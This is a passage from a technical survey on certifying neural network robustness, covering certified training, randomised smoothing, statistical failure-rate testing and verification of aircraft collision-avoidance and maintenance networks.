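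Training with interval propagation often gives better results than training with CROWN and other tighter methods, even though tighter bounds describe the network more accurately. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) examined this puzzle. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, mention two explanations from earlier work. The first is that tighter methods can make the loss jump when the weights change slightly, which makes it harder to minimise. For instance, CROWN's bound can jump when its choice of straight line for an unstable unit changes. The second is that interval training produces networks for which interval bounds are fairly tight.

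Pure interval training sacrifices a lot of ordinary accuracy, so the best recent methods combine it with adversarial training:

$$\text{loss} = (1 - \alpha) \times \text{loss under attack} + \alpha \times \text{loss from interval bounds}$$

The loss under attack underestimates the worst-case loss and the interval loss overestimates it, so a mixture of the two is not a guaranteed bound. This doesn't weaken the certificate, because a sound verifier checks the finished network separately.

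Melis and colleagues' method, AD-CERT, first trains a "teacher" network by adversarial training alone. A "student" network with the same architecture then learns to give the teacher's answers even under attack, while interval bounds keep it easy to verify. These are the results on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value:

| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
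|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 88.7% | 72.4% | About 0% |
| Student | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |

The figure for the teacher is an estimate from ten images, none of which the verifier could certify within 1,000 seconds each. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, used a similar method, CC-Dist, and tested a comparable teacher on 500 images. The verifier certified only 1.2% of them, although the teacher withstood attacks on 73% of the test images. The teacher is probably more robust than the student, but an engineer could certify only the student.

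### Monotonic networks

A monotonic network guarantees the direction of a response instead of its size. For example, a network that predicts a car's stopping distance should never predict a shorter distance at a higher speed. A verifier can check this after training, as in some of the new competition benchmarks, but a designer can also build it into the network. If every weight between the speed input and the output is zero or positive, a rise in speed can never lower the output, because ReLU never decreases as its input rises.

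If a network's output never falls when any input rises, two runs are enough to find the output's exact range for inputs within known limits. Suppose such a network predicts a car's stopping distance from its speed, which is between 20 and 21 m/s, and its load, which is between 100 and 150 kg. Running the network on the two lowest values gives the shortest predicted distance, and running it on the two highest gives the longest.

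Monotonicity alone doesn't limit sensitivity, since a slight rise in speed could still double the predicted distance. A designer can guarantee both monotonicity and bounded sensitivity by taking a network $f$ whose output changes by at most $L$ per unit of speed $v$ and adding $Lv$ to its output. The sum $f(v) + Lv$ never falls as $v$ rises, and its slope never exceeds $2L$.

ReLU networks without negative weights can produce only straight lines and curves that bend upwards, so they cannot model a response that levels off. Sorting units remove this restriction. Monotonicity is of little use for photographs, though, because brightening a particular pixel doesn't consistently make a pedestrian more or less likely.

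### Accuracy of the best current networks

In the largest recent attempt to scale up Lipschitz networks, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), *LipNeXt*, trained models with up to two billion parameters, over 20 times as many as BRONet, a leading design from 2025, used on ImageNet. Keeping convolutions orthogonal takes a lot of computation, so LipNeXt instead shifts some of the numbers in each layer by one pixel, which combines information from neighbouring pixels without changing the length of any vector.

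The table compares these two designs with AD-CERT and CC-Dist, and with SortNet, an older Lipschitz design for L-infinity. "Artificial data" means the developers added computer-generated images to the training set.

| Images and permitted change | Method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 36/255 | LipNeXt, artificial data | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 36/255 | BRONet, artificial data | 87.2% | 78.3% |
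| CIFAR-10, L2 108/255 | LipNeXt, artificial data | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | SortNet | 54.8% | 40.4% |
| ImageNet, L2 36/255 | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, L2 36/255 | BRONet, artificial data | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet, L2 1 | LipNeXt, trained for this size | 41.0% | 22.4% |
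| ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, L-infinity 1/255 | CC-Dist | 28.6% | 14.1% |

One of the networks that Kaulen prepared for the 2026 verification competition did slightly better than AD-CERT at 2/255 on both measures.

The L2 sizes in the table are very small. A change of 36/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, moves each number by about two-thirds of a brightness level on a 256-level scale. In a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the same change moves each number by less than a tenth of a level, and a change with an L2 size of 1 moves each by about two-thirds of a level.

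An L2 certificate of 111/255 on a CIFAR-10 image would also cover every L-infinity change of 2/255, so the two approaches can be roughly compared. LipNeXt's certified accuracy at a slightly smaller L2 size of 108/255 is lower than AD-CERT's at an L-infinity size of 2/255, but LipNeXt classifies many more unaltered images correctly.

Small differences in certified accuracy between methods mean little, because retraining or retuning a method can change its result by as much. When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist in their own set-up, its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 was 59.8%, compared with the 64.6% De Palma had reported, though they concede that more tuning might reduce the gap. In *CTBENCH* (2024), retuning plain interval training raised its certified accuracy on handwritten digits from 97.95% to 98.26%. This gain of 0.31 percentage points is larger than AD-CERT's current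 lead of 0.27 points over interval training.

The gap between these networks and ordinary ones is much larger than these differences. LipNeXt's certificates cover only tiny changes, yet it is 34 percentage points less accurate on unaltered ImageNet photographs than the best ordinary network in Bunzel's comparison. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy in the table is about 35 points below the best accuracy under attack in Bunzel's comparison.

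### Is the loss of accuracy avoidable?

For some tasks, a network provably can't combine the highest accuracy with low sensitivity to small perturbations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes cases in which an accurate classifier relies on many weak clues that such perturbations can erase. Suppose there are two possible labels, and each input has one strong clue that indicates the right label 90% of the time, along with 10,000 weak clues. Each weak clue shifts by 0.03 towards the right label but carries independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the weak clues reduces that standard deviation to 0.01, so their average indicates the right label about 99.9% of the time.

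If an attacker can change every clue by 0.06, the weak clues look exactly as they would for the other label, and the classifier that averages them is wrong about 99.9% of the time. A robust classifier has to ignore them and rely on the strong clue, so its accuracy cannot exceed 90%.

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, found faint patterns in image data that help ordinary classifiers but that robust ones cannot use. They doubt that this makes accurate and robust image classification impossible, because people are usually both accurate and robust. They propose a lack of data as an alternative explanation. They constructed a task for which a robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but the data needed to learn the robust one grows exponentially.

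Experiments support their explanation to some extent. According to Brau and colleagues, Prach and Lampert found that doubling the training set on CIFAR-10 adds about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy. At that rate, a gain of 20 points would take 16 times as much data. Adding artificial images to the training set of one version of LipNeXt raised its certified accuracy at 36/255 from 73.2% to 79.2% and its accuracy on unaltered images from 85.0% to 88.2%. When Hu and colleagues enlarged the network without adding images, its certified accuracy fell.

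Better methods also help. On ImageNet, an earlier Lipschitz network classified 18.8% of unaltered images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 14.2% against L2 changes of up to 1. LipNeXt raised these figures to 41.0% and 22.4% without artificial data. Increasing network size alone now brings small gains, as doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters added only 1.3 points of certified accuracy. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limits against L-infinity changes of 8/255, because specialised Lipschitz designs do better.

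There is little reason to think that robustness to the smallest perturbations in the table must reduce accuracy. A change of a tenth of a brightness level per pixel value doesn't alter what a photograph shows, so a person would give the same answer before and after. A classifier that is accurate and robust to changes of that size therefore exists, but nobody knows how to train a network that matches it and can be certified. Larger perturbations can change what an image shows, as they did for the digits Tramèr and colleagues altered, so no classifier can be both robust to them and always right.

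## What can sampling and statistics certify?

Engineers can also run a network many times on randomly disturbed inputs and count the results. This works for networks too large for a verifier and does not restrict how designers build them. But random trials reveal very little about the worst case, as the example with 10,000 inputs showed.

Randomised smoothing alters the classifier to label many noisy copies of each input and return the most common label. No small perturbation can overturn a clear majority. This guarantee covers the worst case, except for a small chance that the sample of copies was misleading. Statistical testing leaves the network unchanged and bounds how often it fails when disturbances follow an assumed distribution, but a network with a very low failure rate can still have an adversarial example close to every input.

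### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any classifier $f$ into a smoothed classifier $g$:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\ P\big(f(x + \eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here $\eta$ is noise that follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, independently for each input number. If $f$ gives the most common label with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$, no perturbation with an L2 size below

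$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change $g$'s label. The function $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so that a share $p$ of the curve lies to the left. For $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the two positions are 2.33 and −2.33, and the radius is $0.25 \times 4.65 \approx 1.16$.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the input. A perturbation moves the whole cloud, but the old and new clouds overlap, so most of the old votes still count. Among classifiers that give the label 99% of the votes, the most fragile has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement, 2.33 standard deviations from the centre of the cloud. If the input moves towards the boundary by 1, which is two standard deviations, the boundary is 0.33 standard deviations away and the label still gets 63% of the votes. If the input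 moves by 1.16, the vote is tied. Any other classifier with the same initial vote keeps at least as large a share after the same movement.

The proof requires no assumptions about $f$, so $f$ can have any size or architecture. However, the certificate applies only to the vote $g$, so an engineer who installs the original network $f$ instead has no guarantee.

### How many votes it takes

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues therefore use 100 noisy copies to pick the label that is likely the most probable, then use 100,000 new copies to calculate a lower bound on its probability. The bound has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. They group all other labels into one, which simplifies the radius to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the chosen label, the certified radius in the example is about 1.15, slightly below the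 ideal 1.16. If 990 of only 1,000 copies get it, the radius falls to about 0.99.

Even a unanimous vote gives a limited radius. If the label's true probability is $p$, the chance of $n$ unanimous votes is $p^n$, so the lower bound is the $p$ for which this chance is 0.1%:

$$p = 0.001^{1/100{,}000} \approx 0.99993, \qquad \Phi^{-1}(p) \approx 3.8$$

With 100,000 votes, the radius cannot exceed about $3.8\sigma$. A million votes would raise the limit only to about $4.3\sigma$. A much larger radius requires more noise, which hides more of the image.

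The 0.1% risk applies to each image, so an engineer who certifies 299 images this way has up to a 26% chance that at least one certificate is wrong. Reducing the risk to 1 in 30,000 per image lowers the combined risk to about 1%, and the limit on the radius falls only from $3.8\sigma$ to $3.7\sigma$.

Smoothing suits classifiers better than networks that output a quantity, because a nearly unanimous vote can keep the same winner when the cloud moves a long way, while an average starts to shift immediately. Cohen and colleagues mention a more general result that also covers averages. Suppose the landing camera's estimate always lies between −50 and 50 m, and averages 0 m over the noisy copies of an image. The specimen requirement allows pixel changes with an L2 size of up to 4. For this result to guarantee that such changes shift the average by at most 2 m, $\sigma$ would have to be about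 80, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

### Removing the noise before the vote

Networks with ordinary training classify poorly under the amounts of noise that smoothing needs. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, smoothed a CIFAR-10 classifier with $\sigma = 0.5$. The vote gave the right label for 63.4% of images if the network had trained on noisy images, and 8.4% if it had not.

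Another solution is to remove the noise from each copy before the network labels it. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) did this with a diffusion model, a type of network that learns to remove noise from images and is used in many image generators. The certificate remains valid because the denoiser and the classifier together count as $f$. For the ImageNet results, the team used publicly available models without retraining them.

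Diffusion models normally remove noise in hundreds of small steps, but Carlini and colleagues got better results with a single step. They suspect that the extra steps destroy information, since each one also adds a little new noise. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) also warns that errors accumulate over many steps and the process is slow.

The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet at several L2 radii. The two rows with a fixed noise level come from *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025), which tested Carlini and colleagues' method with 10,000 votes per image.

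| Method | Noise level $\sigma$ | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Best for each radius | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% |
| Carlini and colleagues | Best for each radius | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% |
| Same method, fixed noise | 0.5 | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Same method, fixed noise | 1.0 | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.5 or 1.0, chosen for each image | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

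The 0% results from the limited number of votes. With 10,000 votes, the radius cannot exceed about $3.2\sigma$, which is 1.6 for $\sigma = 0.5$.

Sun and colleagues use a second smoothed network to choose the noise level for each image. A perturbation might change this choice, so they also certify the choice and report the smaller of the radii for the choice and the classification. The method certifies some images at a radius of 2.0 and loses little accuracy at small radii. However, a fixed noise level of 0.5 certifies slightly more images at every radius up to 1.5.

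These figures are much better than those for networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit. At an L2 radius of 1, LipNeXt had a certified accuracy of 22.4% and classified 41.0% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 54.3% and 77.1% for Carlini and colleagues. Part of the difference may be because Carlini and colleagues used models trained on extra data. Their method also needs 10,000 runs of the network for each certificate, while LipNeXt needs one.

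The certified changes are still small. Spread evenly over an ImageNet photograph, an L2 change of 0.5 shifts each pixel value by only a third of a brightness level. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that an attacker can use a kind of change the certificate does not cover, such as a rotation.

They also warn against reading a certificate as a sign that an image is genuine. If an attacker has already altered the image enough to change its label, the certificate covers the area around the altered image and certifies the wrong label. An attacker who can see the certificates can also save time by not searching the areas they rule out.

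### The cost of voting in real time

These are reported times for certifying a single image by standard smoothing:

| Processor | Images | Votes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti, a 2018 desktop graphics card (Cohen and colleagues) | ImageNet | 100,000 | 110 s |
| A100, a data-centre processor (Lin and colleagues) | ImageNet | 100,000 | 124 s |
| RTX 4090, a 2022 desktop graphics card (Sun and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 14 s |
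| Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots (Lin and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 100,000 | 92 s |
| Raspberry Pi 4, a hobby computer (Lin and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 100,000 | 691 s |

The networks differ, so the table isn't a comparison of the processors. Choosing the noise level for each image raises Sun and colleagues' time from 14 to 23 seconds.

An aircraft approaching at 70 metres per second covers 7.7 km in the 110 seconds it takes to compute a certificate, so a landing system can't wait for one. Each vote is independent, so engineers could split the votes among many processors, but an aircraft has limited room and power for that hardware.

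Computing time matters much less before approval. Smoothing would take about nine hours to process the 299 test images. Unlike an exact verifier, it always finishes, though it may not certify any radius for an image.

In service, the system could use a smaller vote to choose a label without calculating a radius. Cohen and colleagues did this with 100 noisy copies of an ImageNet photograph in 0.15 seconds. The classifier has to abstain when the vote is too close. It abstained on 12% of photographs with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can also bring the vote close to a tie, and so force an abstention, while staying within the certified radius. The rest of the system therefore needs a safe response to a missing label.

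Lin and colleagues propose a faster method that takes 2.8 seconds on the Jetson and 1.4 seconds on the Raspberry Pi. It runs the network once, treats it as linear near the input and uses a formula to approximate the outcome of the vote. But Cohen and colleagues' radius requires a lower bound on the real probability, and the approximation can be far off. For the CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, a real vote classified 8.4% of images correctly, but the fast method reported 85.4%. Lin and colleagues' bound on the approximation error contains an unknown constant, so engineers cannot use it to correct the radii, which are better understood as estimates than as certificates.

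### Failure rates from testing

Suppose a network fails in each of $n$ independent trials with probability $p$. The chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. If engineers do see none, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, every $p$ for which that chance is below 5%. The highest remaining $p$ satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule behind the 299 images in the specimen requirement. It also makes modest targets practical. About 300 independent trials without a failure would support the SIL 2 limit of 1 failure in 100 emergencies, and about 3,000 would support the SIL 3 limit of 1 in 1,000.

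If a system runs continuously and fails at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, its chance of running $T$ hours without failure is $e^{-\lambda T}$, which falls to 5% when $\lambda T$ is about 3. Aviation's usual target for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight hours. Supporting that target with 95% confidence would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft flying day and night would need 34 years.

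Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that testing therefore cannot establish such rates for conventional flight software. The problem is worse for neural networks. A single failure raises the bound from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, and engineers who retrain the network to correct the failure must restart the test count.

Aviation regulators apply the one-in-a-billion target to whole functions, such as flight control. For software, they rely on assurance levels and do not ask developers to demonstrate the rate by testing.

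### A proposal for statistical certification

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that regulators set numerical limits on the failure rates of AI systems. An authority would first publicly fix the limit and the range of disturbances to which it applies. The developer would then test the system and calculate an upper bound on its failure rate. The system would pass if the bound did not exceed the limit. Testers don't need access to the network's weights, so a regulator or an outside laboratory could repeat the test.

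Setting an acceptable rate would put a number on the EU AI Act's "appropriate level" of robustness. Levy and Perl compare this rate to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will tolerate in return for mobility. They say no major jurisdiction has set such a rate for AI, and they do not specify how an authority should choose one.

The proposed tests use two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA makes random changes to one input and, after each change, records the network's highest confidence in any wrong label. If these scores follow a bell curve, or do so after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses the curve to calculate the probability of a failure. gRoMA repeats this for many inputs of one category, such as images with pedestrians, and averages the results.

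RoMA can report tiny probabilities from few samples because it fits a bell curve to the scores. Suppose the highest score for a wrong label averages 0.20 over 1,000 altered copies of an image, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a score above 0.50 counts as a failure. That threshold is six standard deviations above the average, so the bell curve gives a failure rate of about one in a billion. But 1,000 copies are too few to check whether the scores still follow the curve that far out. If one change in 10,000 caused a failure, the true rate would be 100,000 times the estimate, and the test would have a 90% chance of missing every such change.

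Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness. They cite a comparison on small collision-avoidance networks in which RoMA's results differed from the exact rates by less than 1%. If that means one percentage point, the error could be up to ten million times the one-in-a-billion target.

If the scores do not follow a bell curve, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of disturbances until they do, and declaring the rest uncertified. But a developer who keeps trying ranges until one passes will sometimes succeed by luck, so the authority would have to require new samples for the final test.

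Their worked example is an automatic braking system that must detect pedestrians despite glare, lens scratches and sensor noise. They divide the acceptable failure rate among these disturbances according to how often each occurs. The example contains no measured results, and it mixes units, since the target is one failure in a billion hours but the tools calculate a failure rate per altered image. A camera that takes 10 images per second takes 36,000 per hour. If each image independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a failure, the hourly rate would be 36,000 times the target.

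The number of test images is an even bigger obstacle. gRoMA bounds the error of its average with Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula that takes no advantage of failures being rare. For a margin of one in a billion and 99% confidence, it requires

$$n = \frac{\ln(1/0.01)}{2 \times (10^{-9})^2} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{18}$$

images. At a million images per second, testing would take about 73,000 years. The proposal is much more realistic for a target such as 1 in 100, which by the same formula takes about 23,000 images.

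### Which disturbances the test samples

A failure rate depends on how often the test produces each disturbance, so an authority that fixes only the permitted range has not fully defined the test. For the 28-by-28 digit image with a limit of 0.1 per pixel, a program that changes every pixel independently has a 1 in $2^{784}$ chance of making all of them brighter at once. It would practically never test an evenly brighter image, although changes in lighting often produce one. For the braking system, engineers would have to sample realistic glare, and the result would be only as reliable as their model of it.

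The certified rate also changes if the conditions of use change. Suppose a car's neural network fails on 1 in 10,000 images in clear weather and 1 in 100 in snow. If 1% of images show snow, the overall rate is about 2 in 10,000. If the maker starts selling the car further north and the share of snow images rises to 10%, the rate becomes about 11 in 10,000, although the network hasn't changed.

Levy and Perl accept that a material shift in conditions immediately invalidates the certified rate. They would require a new test after an update or a change of use, and an onboard monitor that brings the vehicle to a safe state when conditions leave the certified range. In the snow example, however, every image is still within that range, so the monitor would also have to track how common each condition is.

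Certified accuracy is an average over a set of test images, so it depends on how often each kind of image occurs, but a smoothing certificate for a particular image does not.

### Allowing for an uncertain distribution

Engineers often know the average and spread of a disturbance but not its exact distribution. *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) presents a way to verify a network for every distribution with a given mean and covariance. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average loss in the worst cases, for example the worst 5%. Limiting this average accounts for how bad failures are as well as how often they occur.

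The price of not knowing the shape is easiest to see for a single error with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. If $q$ is the share of worst cases, their average can be as high as

$$s\,\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}.$$

Suppose the landing camera's error has a standard deviation of 0.5 m. If the error follows a bell curve, the worst 5% of errors in one direction average about 1.0 m. If the shape of the distribution is unknown, they could average up to 2.2 m. For the worst billionth of errors, the average is about 3 m with a bell curve, but could be up to about 16 km if the shape is unknown. A guarantee about such rare errors depends almost entirely on the assumed shape, and RoMA has the same weakness because it assumes a bell curve.

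Kishida's method starts with the distribution of the network's inputs and bounds the effect on the output with quadratic constraints and a semidefinite program, as some verifiers do. The matrix in this program has one row for each input and hidden unit, plus one extra row. A small digit classifier with 784 inputs and 1,000 hidden units would need 1,785 rows, so the method is better suited to small controllers. The experiments include a controller for a system with two state variables.

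The method still requires the correct mean and covariance. If these drift, or if engineers estimated them from too few measurements, the guarantee may not hold. Kishida recommends checking the result against data not used for the estimates.

### The draft standard on statistical methods

ISO and IEC are extending their series on neural network robustness with ISO/IEC 24029-3, whose title describes it as a methodology for the use of statistical methods. It had become a draft international standard by 2 February 2026, when BSI, the British standards body, published an identical text as *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3 Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026). National standards bodies comment and vote on such drafts, so the content could still change.

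A common method would help if it required developers to state the distribution they sampled, the number of independent trials and the confidence level. Two developers who both report a failure rate below 1% could then check whether they had measured the same thing. The acceptable rate would probably still have to come from a regulator or a product standard, since ISO/IEC 24029-2 also leaves its thresholds to others.

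## How far have these methods been taken in safety-critical applications?

Researchers have taken these methods furthest in aircraft collision avoidance, where the networks have only a handful of inputs and engineers already have a table of the advice the networks should give. Few other applications share these advantages. Networks for maintenance, industrial cooling and camera-based detection lack at least one of them, and their results are more modest.

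### ACAS Xu

ACAS X is a family of systems that warn of impending aircraft collisions and advise how to avoid them. One member, ACAS Xu, is for drones and can advise turns as well as climbs and descents. Its designers calculated a score for each piece of advice in every situation on a fine grid of positions, speeds and headings. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and gives the advice with the best score.

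The table is too large for the computers on aircraft. Its raw scores take up hundreds of gigabytes, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026). The part for turns still exceeds 2 GB after being shrunk by a factor of about 180, while a current flight management computer has 512 MB of memory. Researchers therefore trained networks to imitate the table. The prototype had 45 networks, one for each combination of nine time intervals and five possible previous pieces of advice. Each network had five inputs, 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 parameters, so all 45 would fit in about 2.4 MB.

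*Reluplex* (2017) tests its solver on these networks and reports that they were about ten times as large as any that earlier methods could analyse. The paper defines ten properties that the advice should have, such as recommending a strong right turn when a nearby intruder approaches from the left. Each property covers a whole region of the input space, such as every intruder within a certain range of distances, angles and speeds, so proving it guarantees much more than local robustness around one input.

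Reluplex proved six of the ten ACAS Xu properties on every network the team tried. It found counterexamples to two others and timed out on at least one network for each of the remaining two. The team checked six of the ten on only one network each. Verifiers have improved a lot since then, and the best two settled every ACAS Xu case in the 2025 competition.

Ten properties still leave most of a network's behaviour unchecked. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), by an engineer at Collins Aerospace, describes a check of a different collision avoidance network, from Boeing. The Marabou verifier confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 m away, but found that the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. Engineers who rely on hand-written properties find a fault like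 this only if they think of the right property to check.

### Proofs about whole encounters

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2019) analysed whole encounters between two aircraft, because a single piece of good advice does not guarantee that they miss each other. The networks it studied were inspired by ACAS X. A verifier first bounds the networks' outputs to find which advice they could give in each small region of possible situations. A second program then calculates everywhere the aircraft could be a moment later, given limits on how they can move. Repeating these steps until the aircraft have passed each other covers every way the encounter could develop.

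Julian proved that the networks that advise turns and those that advise climbs and descents were both safe under these limits. Potentially unsafe encounters appeared when the limits were looser. To see why, suppose two aircraft are at the same altitude, ten seconds from passing each other, and the network advises one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. A pilot who reaches that rate immediately gains 250 feet. A pilot who gets the same advice but starts to climb after seven seconds gains only 75 feet, which would be a near-collision if the threshold is 100 feet.

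Julian restored the guarantee by changing the system, for instance by making it issue alerts more readily. More alerts can mean more false alarms, which are one of the main complaints about the current system.

### Safety Nets

Christensen and colleagues want the system to give exactly the same advice as the reference table at every grid point, which is a stronger requirement than a list of properties. Their design, called a Safety Net, consists of networks and a small correction table. After training, a program runs the networks on every grid point and stores the right advice wherever they are wrong. In flight, the system checks the correction table first and uses a network only if the situation is not in it.

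They built Safety Nets for two simplified, open-source systems: HCAS, which advises turns, and VCAS, the VerticalCAS system whose conditions Stefani and colleagues divided into cells. The last row of this table is a calculation for comparison and does not come from their paper:

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs per network | 3 | 4 |
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
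| Correct without the correction table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the correction table | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |
| Total size | 4.8 MiB | 222.8 MiB |
| Plain array with one byte of advice per grid point | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

Both systems fit into a flight computer's memory and respond in less than a ten-thousandth of a second, when new advice is due only once a second. Christensen and colleagues compare their sizes with the 4 GiB that a table for the real ACAS X would need. But HCAS and VCAS cover far fewer situations than ACAS X, and a plain array with the best advice for each grid point would be smaller than either Safety Net. More compact storage could reduce the VCAS total to an estimated 20 MiB (a MiB is slightly more than a million bytes), but storing two pieces of advice per byte could also shrink the array to about 17 MiB.

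Compression would matter more for the real system, ACAS Xu, which covers a wider range of conditions than HCAS. HCAS assumes, for example, that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that covering the full range for ACAS Xu at a similar resolution would take about 1.2 billion grid points per network, instead of 53,792. If there were still 40 networks and they were still right 99.65% of the time, the correction table would need about 170 million entries. At 13 bytes per entry, the size they suggest for HCAS, the table would take up 2.2 GB, more than four times the flight computer's memory.

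The guarantee also applies only at the grid points. In flight, the system rounds each measurement to the nearest grid value. HCAS has 41 values for the intruder's bearing, about 9° apart, so rounding can change the bearing by up to 4.5°. For an intruder 20,000 feet away, that shifts the position the system uses by almost 1,600 feet. The original system interpolates between the scores of neighbouring grid points instead of rounding. An earlier hybrid by Damour and colleagues (2021) used verifiers to prove agreement throughout 304,000 boxes between grid points, but only for one pair of aircraft speeds and one time interval.

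Christensen and colleagues argue that running the networks on every grid point also helps to meet EASA's objectives on stability and robustness, including LM-12 and LM-13. This is doubtful for LM-12, which concerns disturbances such as sensor noise. A small measurement error can shift the aircraft's measured state to a neighbouring grid point with completely different advice, and a Safety Net reproduces any such jump in the table exactly. Engineers could easily measure these jumps by comparing neighbouring grid points, since they know the system's answer at every one.

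### Airbus's stress model

Aircraft engineers use slow calculations to predict how loads, such as those from turbulence, stress an airframe. A surrogate is a fast model that approximates them. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, describes a neural-network surrogate that Airbus researchers trained to help tailor maintenance to each aircraft. The network is a research prototype with 216 inputs for loads, two hidden layers and 81 outputs for stresses.

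Its stability requirement, which resembles the limits for a scale, is that each predicted stress must stay within a stated range if every load changes by up to 5%. Ducoffe also lists monotonicity as a requirement for surrogates.

The researchers tested stability at 1,000 points. They first ran an attack, then applied linear relaxation to the points where the attack had failed, and finally ran an exact mixed-integer solver on the few points still unresolved. The first two methods settled most points, so this took much less time than running the exact solver on all 1,000.

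About 45% of the points failed the requirement. The attack alone had found all of these failures, but the proofs were needed to show that it had missed none. Elsewhere in the same slides, Ducoffe says that only about 40% of points are stable for current models, which does not match the 45% failure rate unless the 40% refers to other versions of the network.

Most of the 81 outputs were stable, but about 40% caused the problems. For five of these, the researchers trained separate networks with certified training, which reduced the success rate of attacks by 5 to 10%. So the verification worked well, but the network was not good enough. The results cover only the neighbourhoods of the 1,000 points. A grid with two values for each of the 216 loads would have about $10^{65}$ points, so a Safety Net's exhaustive approach is impossible here.

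### ForMuLA and the bearing estimator

In April 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace published a joint report, Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA). Ducoffe and Povéda (2024) cite it as an example of how formal methods could provide evidence for approval. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, these methods can help assess whether a network is stable and robust and behaves as intended. EASA also says the project addressed the stability of both the learning algorithm and the trained network.

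The example network estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so a wrong one would not immediately endanger a flight. Nobody knows a bearing's true remaining life until it fails, so engineers have no table or calculation to check every estimate against. They can still require that small sensor errors barely change the estimate, and that signs of greater wear never increase it.

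Collins turned the example into a benchmark for the verification competition. Ladner and colleagues describe it as having three convolutional networks, with robustness and monotonicity properties around particular inputs. For monotonicity, the inputs shift by 5 to 20%. A monotonicity proof shows that the estimate responds in the right direction near one set of sensor readings, but not that the estimate is correct.

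The project used statistical methods to check data quality, since formal verification cannot establish whether the training data represent real bearings. EASA's summary of the project gives no pass rates for the properties. It identifies scale as the main obstacle and says that formal methods need further development before they can handle networks with many inputs.

### MLEAP's three use cases

EASA took up the question again in MLEAP, a two-year research project that ended in May 2024. EASA wanted methods and tools that companies could use to meet its objectives, including those on robustness. Airbus Protect, LNE (the French metrology institute) and Numalis carried out the project. Numalis sells a verification tool for neural networks and edits the ISO/IEC 24029 standards, so it has a commercial interest in the use of formal methods.

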